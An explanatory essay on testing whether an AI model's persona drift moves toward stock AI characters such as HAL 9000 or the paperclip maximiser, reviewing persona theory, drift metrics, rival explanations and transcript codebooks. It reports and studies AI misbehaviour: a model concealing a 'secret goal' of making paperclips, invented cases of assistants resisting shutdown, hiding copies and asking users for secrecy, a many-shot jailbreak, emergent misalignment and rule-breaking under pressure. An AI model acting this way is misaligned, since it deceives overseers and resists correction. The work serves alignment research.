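# Testing whether a drifting AI model is moving toward a known AI character

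## AI assistants as characters, and what counts as drift

Persona drift is a change in the character an AI assistant expresses during a conversation. A developer might set up an assistant as a patient maths tutor and find, fifty exchanges later, that it writes like a mystic or complains about its working conditions. One of several possible explanations is that the assistant moves toward a particular AI character it learned from the stories, scripts and forum posts in its training text, such as the computer that fights every attempt to switch it off. Testing that explanation requires some knowledge of how an assistant acquires a character.

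### From text prediction to the Assistant

Developers build AI assistants out of large language models, programs that compute which words are likely to come next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model is trained to do this on a huge collection of books, news articles, computer code and web pages. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. For example, it will continue a news report from its opening, or add another angry post to an angry forum thread.

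To predict text well, a language model has to keep track of more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published on a blog of the AI company Anthropic, describes a base model completing a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he also wants it. In the finished story, David writes her a lukewarm reference. A model can only produce that ending reliably if it keeps track of what each character knows and wants. The essay calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

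Measuring a change in persona requires a tighter definition of the word. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the writing. By this definition, a shift in values is evidence of a new character, but a shift in tone after the subject changes is not.

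A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer formats a text as a dialogue, with the request under a label such as "User" and a space under "Assistant" for the model to fill. Each labelled contribution is called a turn. Post-training then makes helpful replies the norm. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ingredients of post-training as further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning that rewards the kind of replies people prefer, and training against a written specification. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is one such specification, and describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour but acknowledges that the behaviour might not always match it. The Assistant persona is the character that post-training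 produces and that appears when nobody asks for another.

During a conversation, the model works from its context, which is all the text it has been given so far. The context usually starts with a system prompt, a set of developer instructions that the user may never see, followed by all the turns so far, including the model's own. Nobody retrains the model during the conversation, so any change in its character must come from the growing context or from chance, since the model picks each word partly at random.

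System prompts do change the character. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers gave written personas to several models, collected 145,090 posts and comments, and trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas produced each text. It was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% for random guessing, and 50.8% of the time on text from one model family, Gemma. Some of that accuracy may come from subject matter, since a persona with a hobby will write about the hobby. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the prompt affects what the model writes than that the model has adopted the persona's values.

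*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) similarly distinguishes the persona a prompt requests from the persona a model expresses, and puts the distinction in a formula. Let c be the system prompt, x the situation, y a reply, and s(x, y) a score for how strongly the reply shows persona p. The model's expression of p is the average of s(x, y) over the replies it would give to x under c. The same notation can describe drift as a change in this average when earlier turns are added and c and x stay fixed.

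### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah combined these ideas, which they credit to earlier writers, into a theory with two claims. The first is that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters, and real and invented AI systems. The second is that post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character.

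A more formal version treats training as the weighing of evidence. The base model holds a spread of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example, a request x with a reply y, raises the weight of the characters that would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona).

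As an invented example, suppose a model starts with 90% of its weight on a competent and honest programmer, who would put an unrequested security hole into a piece of code 0.1% of the time. Another 9% is on a careless programmer, who would do so 20% of the time, and 1% is on a malicious one, who would do so 50% of the time. After a single example with such a hole, the weight on the careless programmer rises to about 75% and the weight on the malicious one to about 21%.

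This is how the theory accounts for emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained only to write insecure code also began to express wishes to harm humans. The wider change did not occur when the training prompts asked for insecure code outright. That also fits the theory, because writing bad code on request reveals little about a programmer's character.

Readers of the essay objected that it explains results after the fact. They argued that most insecure code comes from careless people, so a model that stayed benign would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The objection has some merit, and in the invented numbers above the careless programmer is more likely than the malicious one. But the theory only requires malice to become more likely than it was before the training, and the experiments did find an increase. A surprising prediction made in advance would still be stronger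 evidence.

Marks and colleagues also caution that post-training may not produce one coherent Assistant. It leaves a distribution over Assistant characters, which the conversation continues to shift. They apply this to a known way around safety training, in which an attacker fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The model treats the examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. By the same reasoning, a long and unusual conversation should be able to change an assistant's character without anyone intending it.

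The theory also doesn't require a model to stay in character all the time. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, and the output eventually turned into something like raw training text. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, replied with the rest of a computer script. In both cases the Assistant disappears and no other character replaces it.

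In other awkward cases, the Assistant behaves as no person would. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered that it was not, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to a model simulating the Assistant badly, and they compare the model to an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the error or may not know better. The error would count against the theory only if the number served some purpose outside the story, such as a coded message.

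That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute from transcripts, because a defender can always call behaviour unlike a person's a failed portrayal. It also creates a practical problem for anyone studying drift, because a contradiction at turn 30 could come from a new character or from a poor portrayal of the old one.

The largest open question is how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. The essay describes a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system, with no aims apart from those of the characters it runs. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between personas, or the model might follow a story in which the Assistant is only one of the characters. If that story were about a helpful machine that slowly goes wrong,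 the Assistant could go wrong too, even though nothing in its own psychology inclined it to. In a long conversation this would look very much like drift toward an AI archetype, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell the two apart from the text alone.

The evidence for a hidden agent with steady goals is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue layout, treated it as a fragment of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. That counts against such an agent. But some of the Assistant's preferences also affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's sentence about a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks the model had to do. It gave 88% probability to the outcome that would assign it the task it preferred and 1% to the other. Across many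 versions of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes close to equal probability. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating the text themselves, while base models cannot, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant character.

Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the matter. Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, expresses confidence that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete or will still hold as post-training grows.

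### AI archetypes and the secret paperclip goal

An AI archetype is a recurring kind of AI character in training text. One is the machine that resists shutdown, such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills to avoid disconnection. Another is the machine at war with humanity, as in the Terminator films. A third, from writing on AI risk, is the paperclip maximiser, a system that sacrifices everything else to a trivial goal. The obliging chatbot is a harmless archetype. Marks and colleagues report that when a model is acting as an assistant, internal features that respond to characters like Amazon's Alexa are often active.

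The obliging chatbot is a poor target for a test of drift because it overlaps heavily with the Assistant persona. Text about earlier chatbots enters the training data of later ones, and a model that drifted toward this character might appear to move very little.

Drift toward a human archetype needs to be distinguished from drift toward an AI character. Lu and colleagues measured how far a model's internal activity lies from its default character, the Assistant. In the base models they tested, the Assistant end of this scale favoured helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and suppressed spiritual ones. When they pushed post-trained models hard toward the other end, the replies often became mystical and theatrical. An assistant that starts to write like a prophet has therefore moved away from its default without moving closer to an AI character such as HAL 9000, so leaving the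 default is not enough to show drift toward an AI character.

Claude Opus 4 provides a clear example of a model drawing on an AI archetype. Marks and colleagues asked it what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the beginning of its answer themselves, a technique called prefilling. The prefilled text began a passage of private reasoning and stopped mid-sentence at "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". Claude continued with "making paperclips", planned how to hide the goal, and then gave an ordinary, friendly answer to the question.

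The experimenters supplied most of the sinister material here. Their prefill established that the speaker had a secret goal and meant to conceal it, so any fluent continuation had to name something. The model was partly following the prompt, but the prefill did not mention paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded this particular goal. They infer that the model treated the Assistant as an AI and took a plausible secret from stock AI characters in its training text. This inference is good, but it rests on one printed completion, with no count of how often paperclips came up. A useful comparison would keep the same prefill but change the speaker to, say, a human shop assistant. If the paperclips no longer appeared, that would be stronger evidence that they depend on the speaker being an AI.

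Prompt following and an archetype can thus both shape a single sentence, with the prompt calling for a certain kind of content and the training text supplying the specifics. A researcher who has to give the whole sentence one label will be partly wrong.

### What counts as drift

Researchers use "drift" for several different measurements. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean a slide into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is uncharacteristic of the model's usual persona, so they compare the model with the default Assistant. Wu (2026), in *Best Friends, Not Forever*, studied AI companions and compared them with the role a developer had assigned. Wu calls the loss of that role, its values or its style "persona collapse", and gradual or recurrent erosion "behavioural drift".

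Whether a model has drifted depends on the reference character. If a companion drops its assigned role and becomes a polite generic assistant, it has drifted by Wu's standard but returned to its reference character by that of Lu and colleagues. The result can also depend on how drift is measured. Wu found that a questionnaire and turn-by-turn judgments of the same models disagreed, and that the questionnaire results varied with the evaluator.

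*SPASM* (2026) puts a number on the change. The researchers ask the model a few questions before the conversation begins, for example what motivates it at this stage of its life, and repeat them later on. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drift at turn t is the distance between the two lists:

Drift(t) = d(emb(answer at t), emb(answer at the start)).

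This measures how far the answers have moved but not what they have moved toward. It would give the same score to a model that had become HAL 9000 and to one that had become a pirate.

Another weakness is that any long context might alter a model's answers. *ContextEcho* (2026) addresses this by asking a model 25 test questions after part of a long coding session, asking the same questions after a filler conversation, and counting only the gap between the two average scores as drift.

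Two runs of the same model on the same conversation will differ somewhat by chance, even at the first turn. From here on, drift therefore means a change in the model's expressed character over a conversation that exceeds the variation between repeated runs. This definition does not specify a cause or direction, so both can be tested.

The running example is an invented case. A developer writes in the system prompt that the assistant is this one conversation, that it ends when the conversation ends, and that it has no stake in later versions of the model. At turn 2 the assistant describes itself in those terms. By turn 20 it writes that it wants its successors to survive.

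The persona selection model gives some reason to expect that an assistant trained to accept shutdown could drift toward a character that resists it. Marks and colleagues observe that fictional characters are rarely comfortable with being turned off or having no lasting memory, while machines determined to keep existing are common in fiction. A developer who wants an assistant with that comfort is therefore asking for a character with few examples in the training text, when a well-known alternative has many. *When Personas Become Self-Relevant*, a small study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is the closest experiment. It framed the assistant persona as either "attached" or "detached" and measured how far threats to the model shifted its internal activity along the line between the two.

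Still, we can't tell from the sentence at turn 20 alone what produced it. The assistant could have been taking on the character of the self-preserving machine from fiction. It could also have lost coherence, copied the user's hopes, responded to a situation that invites such a speech, or returned to a default Assistant that talks this way whenever the system prompt's influence weakens.

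## What each rival explanation predicts

According to the archetype claim, a drifting assistant moves toward a particular AI character from its training text. For this to be true, conversations with different starting personas and topics must end near the same character (convergence), and that character must fit the endings better than similar characters do (specificity). The model must also have learned the character during pretraining.

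The running example is a single conversation, so it can't show convergence. To show that, a maths tutor explaining fractions and a travel agent planning a trip to Lyon would also have to end up resisting shutdown.

### Measuring convergence and specificity

A simple measure of convergence compares how far apart the conversations are at the end with how far apart they were at the start:

convergence = 1 − (average distance between endings) / (average distance between beginnings).

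The value is 0 if the conversations stay as far apart as they began and 1 if they all end in the same place. A high value doesn't guarantee a character, because the endings would also be very close together if every assistant ended up repeating "thank you".

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns and looked for common endings. They used 20 topics, turned each reply into a list of numbers, as the *SPASM* researchers did, and subtracted the topic's average. The debates started in similar regions and then separated by model. When the researchers repeated some of the debates, each model again ended in a similar region. The separation also remained when they gave the copies neutral roles instead of supporter and opponent. This is some evidence that debates by the same model converge,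 but not that all models approach one character.

One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endings. Every model scored above 1, which they take as a sign of separation, but the score can't fall below 1 because the squared distance already includes the spread of both sets of endings. Two models with identical endings would score 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence.

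Whether the drift looks specific to one character depends on which other characters it is compared with. If the suspected target is HAL 9000, a pirate is a poor comparison, because almost any conversation about shutdown is closer to HAL than to a pirate. Better comparisons differ from HAL in one feature at a time, such as a human prisoner who fears execution or a robot that accepts being switched off. If the endings of the conversations fit the prisoner as well as they fit HAL, the assistant may have picked up an ordinary human fear of death.

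Distance from the default Assistant can't replace this comparison. Lu and colleagues had models play a wide range of characters and calculated a role vector for each one by averaging the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. Models pushed away from the Assistant also took on different kinds of characters. Qwen 3 32B often invented a human life story, Gemma 2 27B more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama 3.3 70B divided about evenly between human and nonhuman ones.

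*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that pretraining text can shape an assistant's character. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on text that portrayed AI in different ways. These portrayals affected how the finished models behaved in scenarios where misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown, had some appeal. The result supports the claim about origin, but it doesn't show drift because the scenarios weren't long conversations.

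### The rival explanations

Degradation is a loss of coherence, such as repetition, contradiction or failure at tasks the model could do earlier. It can produce strange remarks about survival, but they should come mixed with other errors and be no more common than strange remarks about anything else. If length alone is the cause, any text of the same length should have the same effect. *ContextEcho* found a larger shift after real coding sessions than after filler of equal length, so length alone doesn't explain the shift. The particular history doesn't explain it either, because shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had effects comparable to the real ones. The size of the shift is uncertain, because the average shifts measured by five judge models (language models that grade transcripts) differed even in sign.

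Mirroring means copying the user's framing, claims, mood or vocabulary, so the model needs access to something it can copy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then had models write political explanations with and without access to those conversations. The explanations reflected a participant's views more strongly only when the model could infer those views. Flattery depended less on information about the participant. Llama 4 Scout's rate of overly agreeable advice rose by 15% even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the participant.

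If the assistant is mirroring its user, a user who never mentions shutdown, survival or later models gives it little to mirror, and a different user should bring out a different character. Ideally, a human user would be replaced with another human, because a model may respond differently to a simulated one. In *PRISM-X* (2026), the model tended to become more sycophantic the turn after a human user did, but less sycophantic the turn after a simulated user did.

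Prompt following means producing a character because the instructions or the situation call for it. A user who asks for a dying computer's last words will probably get them, and such a request can also build up over many turns. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Some apparent drift may therefore be a series of separate responses to increasingly odd messages. A quick check is to send the turn-20 message in a fresh conversation with the same system prompt. If the same character appears at once, the earlier turns contributed little.

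The model may also lose its specified persona and return to its default behavior. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work on why this happens, including the hypothesis that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, to seven models and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. On personality tests, the models moved away from their assigned characters and toward the answers they gave without a persona. The main results average over all eight characters, so they can't show whether HAL lasted longer than the others. Because drift can be a return to default, anyone who finds resistance to shutdown at turn 20 should check what the model writes about shutdown without a system prompt.

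Finally, post-training might create a character besides the default Assistant, or leave habits that appear only in long conversations. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation far more than the other models did. This could be such a habit, but nobody can tell without testing the base model. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found internal features in post-trained models that their base models lack. These features were rare, under 1% in one study, but some were active when the model answered questions about its emotions. They could contribute to a speech about wanting to survive.

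The table lists what each explanation predicts. These predictions follow from the definitions and assume that no other cause is involved.

| Explanation | Content the user never raised | Coherence | Change of user | Change of starting persona | Agreement between models | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI archetype | Details typical of the named character | Intact | Same character | Same ending | Likely if they trained on similar text | Move toward the named character, which the base model also represents |
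| Degradation | Scattered errors and fragments | Falls | Little effect at equal length | Different kinds of breakdown | Depends on how well each model handles long text | No steady movement toward one character |
| Mirroring | Little beyond what the model can infer about the user | Intact | New character | Similar ending with the same user | All follow the user, to different degrees | Change with the user's views and mood |
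| Prompt following | Only what the situation invites | Intact | Little effect if the requests stay the same | Ending changes if the persona still governs the replies | Likely if they interpret the prompt alike | Match the requested role, even in a fresh conversation |
| Return to default | The default Assistant's usual remarks | Intact | Same default | Same default | Varies with each developer's default | Move toward the Assistant |
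| Character made by post-training | Themes typical of that model | Intact | Same character | Same ending | Mostly among one developer's models | Depend on features that the base model lacks |

The archetype and post-training explanations make nearly the same predictions except in the last two columns. If the same character returns with every user and every starting persona, mirroring becomes unlikely, but post-training remains a good explanation. Comparing models from several companies and examining base models can help distinguish post-training from an archetype. Neither test is decisive, because a character that began in one model's post-training could appear in a later model's pretraining text and be learned as an archetype.

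### How much a piece of evidence counts

An observation favours the archetype over a rival if it is more likely under the archetype than under the rival. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. The probabilities in the example below are invented.

Suppose the user has been asking about shutdown and the assistant expresses fear of it. This might happen in 60% of such conversations if the archetype claim is true, and in 50% if the assistant is only mirroring the user:

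0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2.

The frightened speech is weak evidence for the archetype over mirroring, even though it might be the most memorable part of the transcript. A researcher who started with odds of 1 to 4 for the archetype, or a 20% probability, would move only to 1.2 to 4, or about 23%.

Now suppose that nobody has mentioned copies or backups, and the assistant sets out a plan to preserve copies of itself. This might happen in 20% of conversations under the archetype and 2% under mirroring:

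0.2 / 0.02 = 10.

The same researcher's odds would now rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. The ratio of 10 applies only to the comparison with mirroring. If a character made by post-training would produce such a plan as often as the archetype would, the plan doesn't help distinguish between those two explanations.

Conversations without a plan are also evidence. The archetype explanation predicts that 80% of conversations would lack one, and mirroring predicts 98%, so a single conversation without a plan is only weak evidence for mirroring. But 20 independent conversations without one would favour mirroring by about 58 to 1. A researcher who publishes only the alarming transcripts leaves this evidence out.

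In a real study, these probabilities should come from controls. For example, researchers could estimate the 2% by counting how often such plans appear in conversations designed to produce only mirroring.

Multiplying the ratios for every label, or code, that a coder gives one transcript can overstate the evidence, because the codes may depend on each other. Suppose the assistant also asks the user to keep its plan secret, and this request appears in half of all conversations that contain a plan, whatever the cause of the plan, and in no others. The request's overall probability is then 0.1 under the archetype and 0.01 under mirroring, which again gives a ratio of 10. Multiplying the two ratios would give 100 and raise the researcher's probability to 96%, but the combined ratio should still be 10, because the request adds no evidence once the researcher has counted the plan.

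That is a mistake because, once the plan is in the transcript, the request for secrecy is equally likely under both explanations. The correct ratio is therefore still 10, and the probability is still 71%. The same problem affects real transcripts because a model continues its own earlier text. One sentence about survival makes further sentences about survival more likely, whatever prompted the first one.

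Separate conversations with different users and topics are much closer to independent evidence than answers within one conversation. *ContextEcho* follows this principle in its analysis of many sessions, estimating uncertainty by resampling whole sessions instead of individual answers.

### Explanations can combine

The archetype and mirroring could both contribute to the same conversation, although the likelihood example treats them as alternatives. In the running example, the system prompt might lose influence, the user might ask what the assistant hopes for, and a story about a self-preserving machine might supply the plan to save copies. Claude's secret paperclip goal also had more than one source.

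In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) argues that memory, goals, style and role are distinct aspects of an AI system's identity and can fail separately. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments, but it suggests that researchers can look for the cause of each change separately, since an assistant might copy the user's vocabulary while its goals return to the default.

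Ko and Geiping found mixtures of this kind when they paired two different models. A model's last reply usually fell between its own usual ending and its partner's. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way toward its partner's ending, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. All the models also moved considerably in other directions, so their own habits and their partner's did not fully explain where they ended up.

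Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a different mixture of effects. In long conversations built around practical tasks, the models lost their assigned personas and became more like their defaults. Their answers to general instructions also got worse later in these conversations, with or without a persona, which is a sign of degradation.

If several causes are at work, researchers can find out how much each contributes by changing one at a time. For example, they could repeat the system prompt at turn 19 and leave the user's messages unchanged. If the plan to preserve copies then disappears, the fading prompt was a necessary part of the explanation, though the plan could still have come from the archetype.

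### What to decide before reading the transcripts

Fiction contains so many machines that a reader can nearly always find one that fits. An assistant that fears shutdown resembles HAL 9000, an affectionate one resembles Samantha from the film *Her*, and one that wonders whether it has feelings resembles Data from *Star Trek*. As another invented example, suppose a researcher has 20 AI characters in mind and each has a 5% chance of seeming to fit an ordinary transcript. If the matches are independent, the chance that at least one fits is

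1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A researcher who chooses the archetype after reading the transcript would therefore find a match about two times in three, even if archetypes had no effect. To avoid this, researchers need to write down the character, its expected features and the matched alternatives before reading the transcript. The features should be specific. "Seems unsettling" would fit any of the three films or series above, while "conceals a plan to prevent disconnection" fits HAL much better than Data.

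Researchers also need to measure how much repeated runs vary, because only a change larger than that variation counts as drift. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, propose a minimum threshold for a related problem, in which a company replaces the model behind an AI agent but keeps its persona, memory and rules. They first ran each model twice with an identical set-up. They then counted a change of model as drift only if its effect was statistically significant and larger than the difference between the two identical runs.

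The experiment measured how often three models followed workplace rules under pressure. Repeating the same set-up changed the rate by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Replacing GLM-5.3-Flash with Gemma4-31B changed it by 3.3 points, which counted as drift. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced GLM-5.3-Flash, the change was 0.7 points, which is within the range for repeated runs and did not count as drift.

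The difference would not have shown up in the models' own statements. Before the tests, all three models said in every run that they were strongly committed to the rules, but with the standard set-up they broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2% of runs. Similarly, asking an assistant whether it accepts being shut down could miss a change that would appear in a task where it could preserve itself.

To apply the floor to a long conversation, researchers would keep the model and system prompt the same and change only the number of turns. They would need repeated runs at turn 20 as well as at turn 2, because conversations can become more varied as they go on. A single transcript would not be enough, because individual replies vary much more than the averages over hundreds of runs that Kang and colleagues compared. If 3 in 100 fresh conversations already include a wish for successors to survive, a single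 such wish at turn 20 is poor evidence that the assistant has drifted.

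## Coding transcripts for persona content

Once researchers have chosen a character to look for, they need a codebook, which is a written set of rules for recognising the character's features in a transcript. Each rule defines one code and must be clear enough that two coders working separately would usually apply that code to the same messages.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied chatbot conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They wrote 28 codes and applied them to 391,562 messages. For each code, they listed what to include and exclude, with examples of each. Their code for metaphysical themes covers a message in which a chatbot calls itself "The Mirror" and tells the user "You invoked me", but not one in which a chatbot promises to "consciously work" on asking more questions.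 A search for "conscious" would wrongly count the second message.

### Codes for AI characters and their human counterparts

These 28 codes include claims of sentience and talk of awakening, but not hidden goals, confinement or several other features of AI archetypes. A test of drift toward an archetype therefore needs its own codes. The table lists six suggested codes, with invented examples.

| Code | What it covers | Example | Near miss | Human counterpart |
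|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Wanting or trying to avoid its own end or replacement | "Don't close this chat. I won't survive it." | "Save your file before you close this chat." | A prisoner begs for a delay to his execution |
| Hidden goals | Having an aim that it conceals from someone | "They think I'm only sorting their invoices." | "I can't share my instructions." | A spy conceals her mission |
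| Confinement | Being held or restrained against its will | "They keep me locked behind this text box." | "I can't open web pages in this chat." | A hostage describes a locked room |
| Awakening | Becoming conscious or discovering a true self | "I woke up while you were talking to me." | "I wasn't conscious of the bug in line 3." | A convert describes a spiritual rebirth |
| Collective identity | Belonging to a shared mind, or to a group of AIs with common interests | "Every copy of me is part of one mind." | "Now we divide both sides by 3." | A cult member stops using the word "I" |
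| Servility | Placing itself beneath the user, beyond ordinary politeness | "My only purpose is to obey you." | "I'm happy to help with that." | A servant swears to obey his master |

Comparing AI characters with their close human counterparts is needed to test whether the drift is specific to an AI character. To keep the comparison fair, coders can apply the same rule to both and separately record what kind of speaker each message requires. "Please don't let this be the end" could come from HAL 9000 or a prisoner, but "copy me to your laptop" could only come from a machine. Suppose coders find 30 messages that express self-preservation, and 27 of them would suit a human just as well. The assistant has shown a fear of ending, but there is little evidence that the fear belongs to an AI character. Even the other three messages are ambiguous, because the model might be portraying a human fear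 of death and adapting the details to software.

The default Assistant is already obliging, so a count of servile messages means little until researchers compare it with a count from the same model without a system prompt.

Moore and colleagues started with 53 codes. Over three rounds, people and a judge model labelled the same messages, and the researchers revised the rules where the labels disagreed. They developed the codes partly by reading the same conversations in which they later counted them. That is reasonable for describing those conversations, but a test of the archetype claim should use one set of conversations to write the codes and another to count them, so that nobody chooses codes to fit the results.

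### When content counts as new

The plan to save copies in the previous section was strong evidence against mirroring because nobody had mentioned copies. A codebook can generalize this by counting content as new only if neither the user nor the prompt introduced it. The prompt here includes the system prompt and any other text supplied to the model, such as a pasted article or search results.

The rule applies to ideas as well as words. If the user has talked about "pulling the plug", the assistant adds nothing new by mentioning shutdown. A question can also introduce an idea. If the user asks "Do you ever wish you could escape?" and the assistant says it does, the wish isn't new, though a detailed escape plan might be.

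Coders should record the topic and the attitude separately. In the running example, the system prompt described the assistant as having no stake in later versions of the model, but by turn 20 its replies expressed a wish for its successors to survive. The topic isn't new, because the prompt mentioned later versions. The wish is new if the user never suggested it, but it is weaker evidence than a wish about something nobody had mentioned, because the prompt raised the idea of such a wish by ruling it out.

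Coders should count a repeated idea only once, since the model may simply be continuing its own text. For example, if the assistant first mentions hidden copies at turn 12 and returns to them at turns 15 and 20, that counts as one new idea.

One user studied by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into other conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot wrote the original, but the user introduced it in each later conversation. Anyone who coded those conversations separately, without checking the user's messages, might conclude that the same mystical character kept appearing on its own.

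Coders need the whole conversation up to a message to apply the novelty rule. Moore and colleagues showed their coders only the three messages before it, which is often enough to recognise a claim of sentience but not to tell whether the user raised the subject 40 messages earlier.

New content makes mirroring and prompt following less likely, but it could still come from degradation or post-training.

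### Codes for incoherence, echo and compliance

If the codebook lists only AI characters, coders have no other category for a strange message. It therefore also needs codes for degradation, mirroring and prompt following. A message can receive several codes, since an assistant might beg in broken sentences not to be shut down.

The incoherence code covers the signs of degradation described earlier, as well as broken grammar and replies unrelated to the question. It excludes writing that is strange but coherent. "I am the lamp that burns in the server room" is an odd thing for a maths tutor to write, but it is grammatical and could belong to a mystical character. When Lu and colleagues labelled replies from models pushed away from the Assistant, their judge model used separate labels for nonsense, for theatrical or esoteric replies, and for replies that both claimed and denied being an AI.

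Moore and colleagues' code for reflective summaries is a useful starting point for identifying where the assistant echoes the user. It covers a chatbot restating what the user has written, but excludes summaries the user requested and interpretations that add something substantial. The second exclusion lets a coder separate echoed content from new content within a message. For example, if the user writes, "It must be lonely in there," and the assistant replies, "It is lonely in here, and I've started hiding copies of myself," the coder would mark the loneliness as an echo and the hidden copies as new.

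*SPASM* uses "echoing" to mean that one speaker takes over the other's role. For example, a client who came for advice might start giving it. A codebook should separate this from repeated wording, because an assistant can borrow a user's phrases and still behave like an assistant.

The compliance code covers content that the user or the prompt requested. If a user asks for a story about a robot that begs for its life, the begging is coded as compliance. If the assistant keeps begging in its own voice after the story ends, the message also gets the self-preservation code. Moore and colleagues made a similar distinction by excluding text that a chatbot drafts for someone else, such as a poem for the user to send to a friend. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, and they revised their instructions many times to help the judge model tell role-play from what users actually meant.

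### What existing measures leave out

Lu and colleagues used two sets of labels. They used the first to sort replies from models told to play a role. A reply was "fully role-playing" if the model took on the role without mentioning that it was an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's features. The third label, "no role-playing", covered refusals and replies that ignored the role.

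This works well for a pirate but badly for HAL 9000, who has good reason to mention that he is a computer. A model that wrote "I am an AI, and I can't let you disconnect me" could be playing HAL perfectly and still be coded as only "somewhat role-playing".

The second set recorded whether a model spoke as the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical one. Under the judge model's instructions, any reply that mentioned being created by an AI company counted as the Assistant, and any reply with a human name counted as human. A reply also counted as human if it implied inner experience and wasn't clearly from an AI assistant. An assistant that named its developer and then described a secret plan would therefore still count as the Assistant, and a machine that described feeling afraid might count as human. The labels suited Lu and colleagues' purpose of finding out when models stopped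 identifying as the Assistant. But they are based on what the speaker claims to be, so they could easily fail to reflect a change in its goals.

*SPASM*'s drift score, as noted earlier, measures how far a model's answers have moved but not what they have moved toward. Besides motivation, the questions cover the model's values and how it copes with stress. The researchers ask them in a separate copy of the conversation, so they don't affect what follows. The score compares the answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning:

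Drift(t) = 1 − cos(a₀, aₜ),

where a₀ is the embedding of the answer before the conversation and aₜ is the embedding at turn t. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, which gives a drift of 0. The highest possible drift is 2.

Two answers can drift equally far from the original and still differ greatly from each other. Suppose embeddings contained only two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands. The original answer is (1, 0), an answer in the style of HAL is (0.8, 0.6) and an answer in the style of a pirate is (0.8, −0.6). The HAL and pirate answers each have a cosine of 0.8 with the original, so both have a drift of 0.2. But their cosine with each other is 0.28, which puts them 0.72 apart. To tell such cases apart, researchers could ask the same questions of a model playing HAL, a model playing a prisoner and a model with no persona, then check which model's answers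 the drifting model is moving toward.

The score can also rise when the model confuses its own messages with its partner's. *SPASM* compared an ordinary transcript with a version that labelled every earlier message as the model's or its partner's. The labels reduced the drift in GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress by 0.042 on average, but had no reliable effect on DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about motivation. At least some of GPT-4o-mini's drift therefore came from how the conversation was presented to it.

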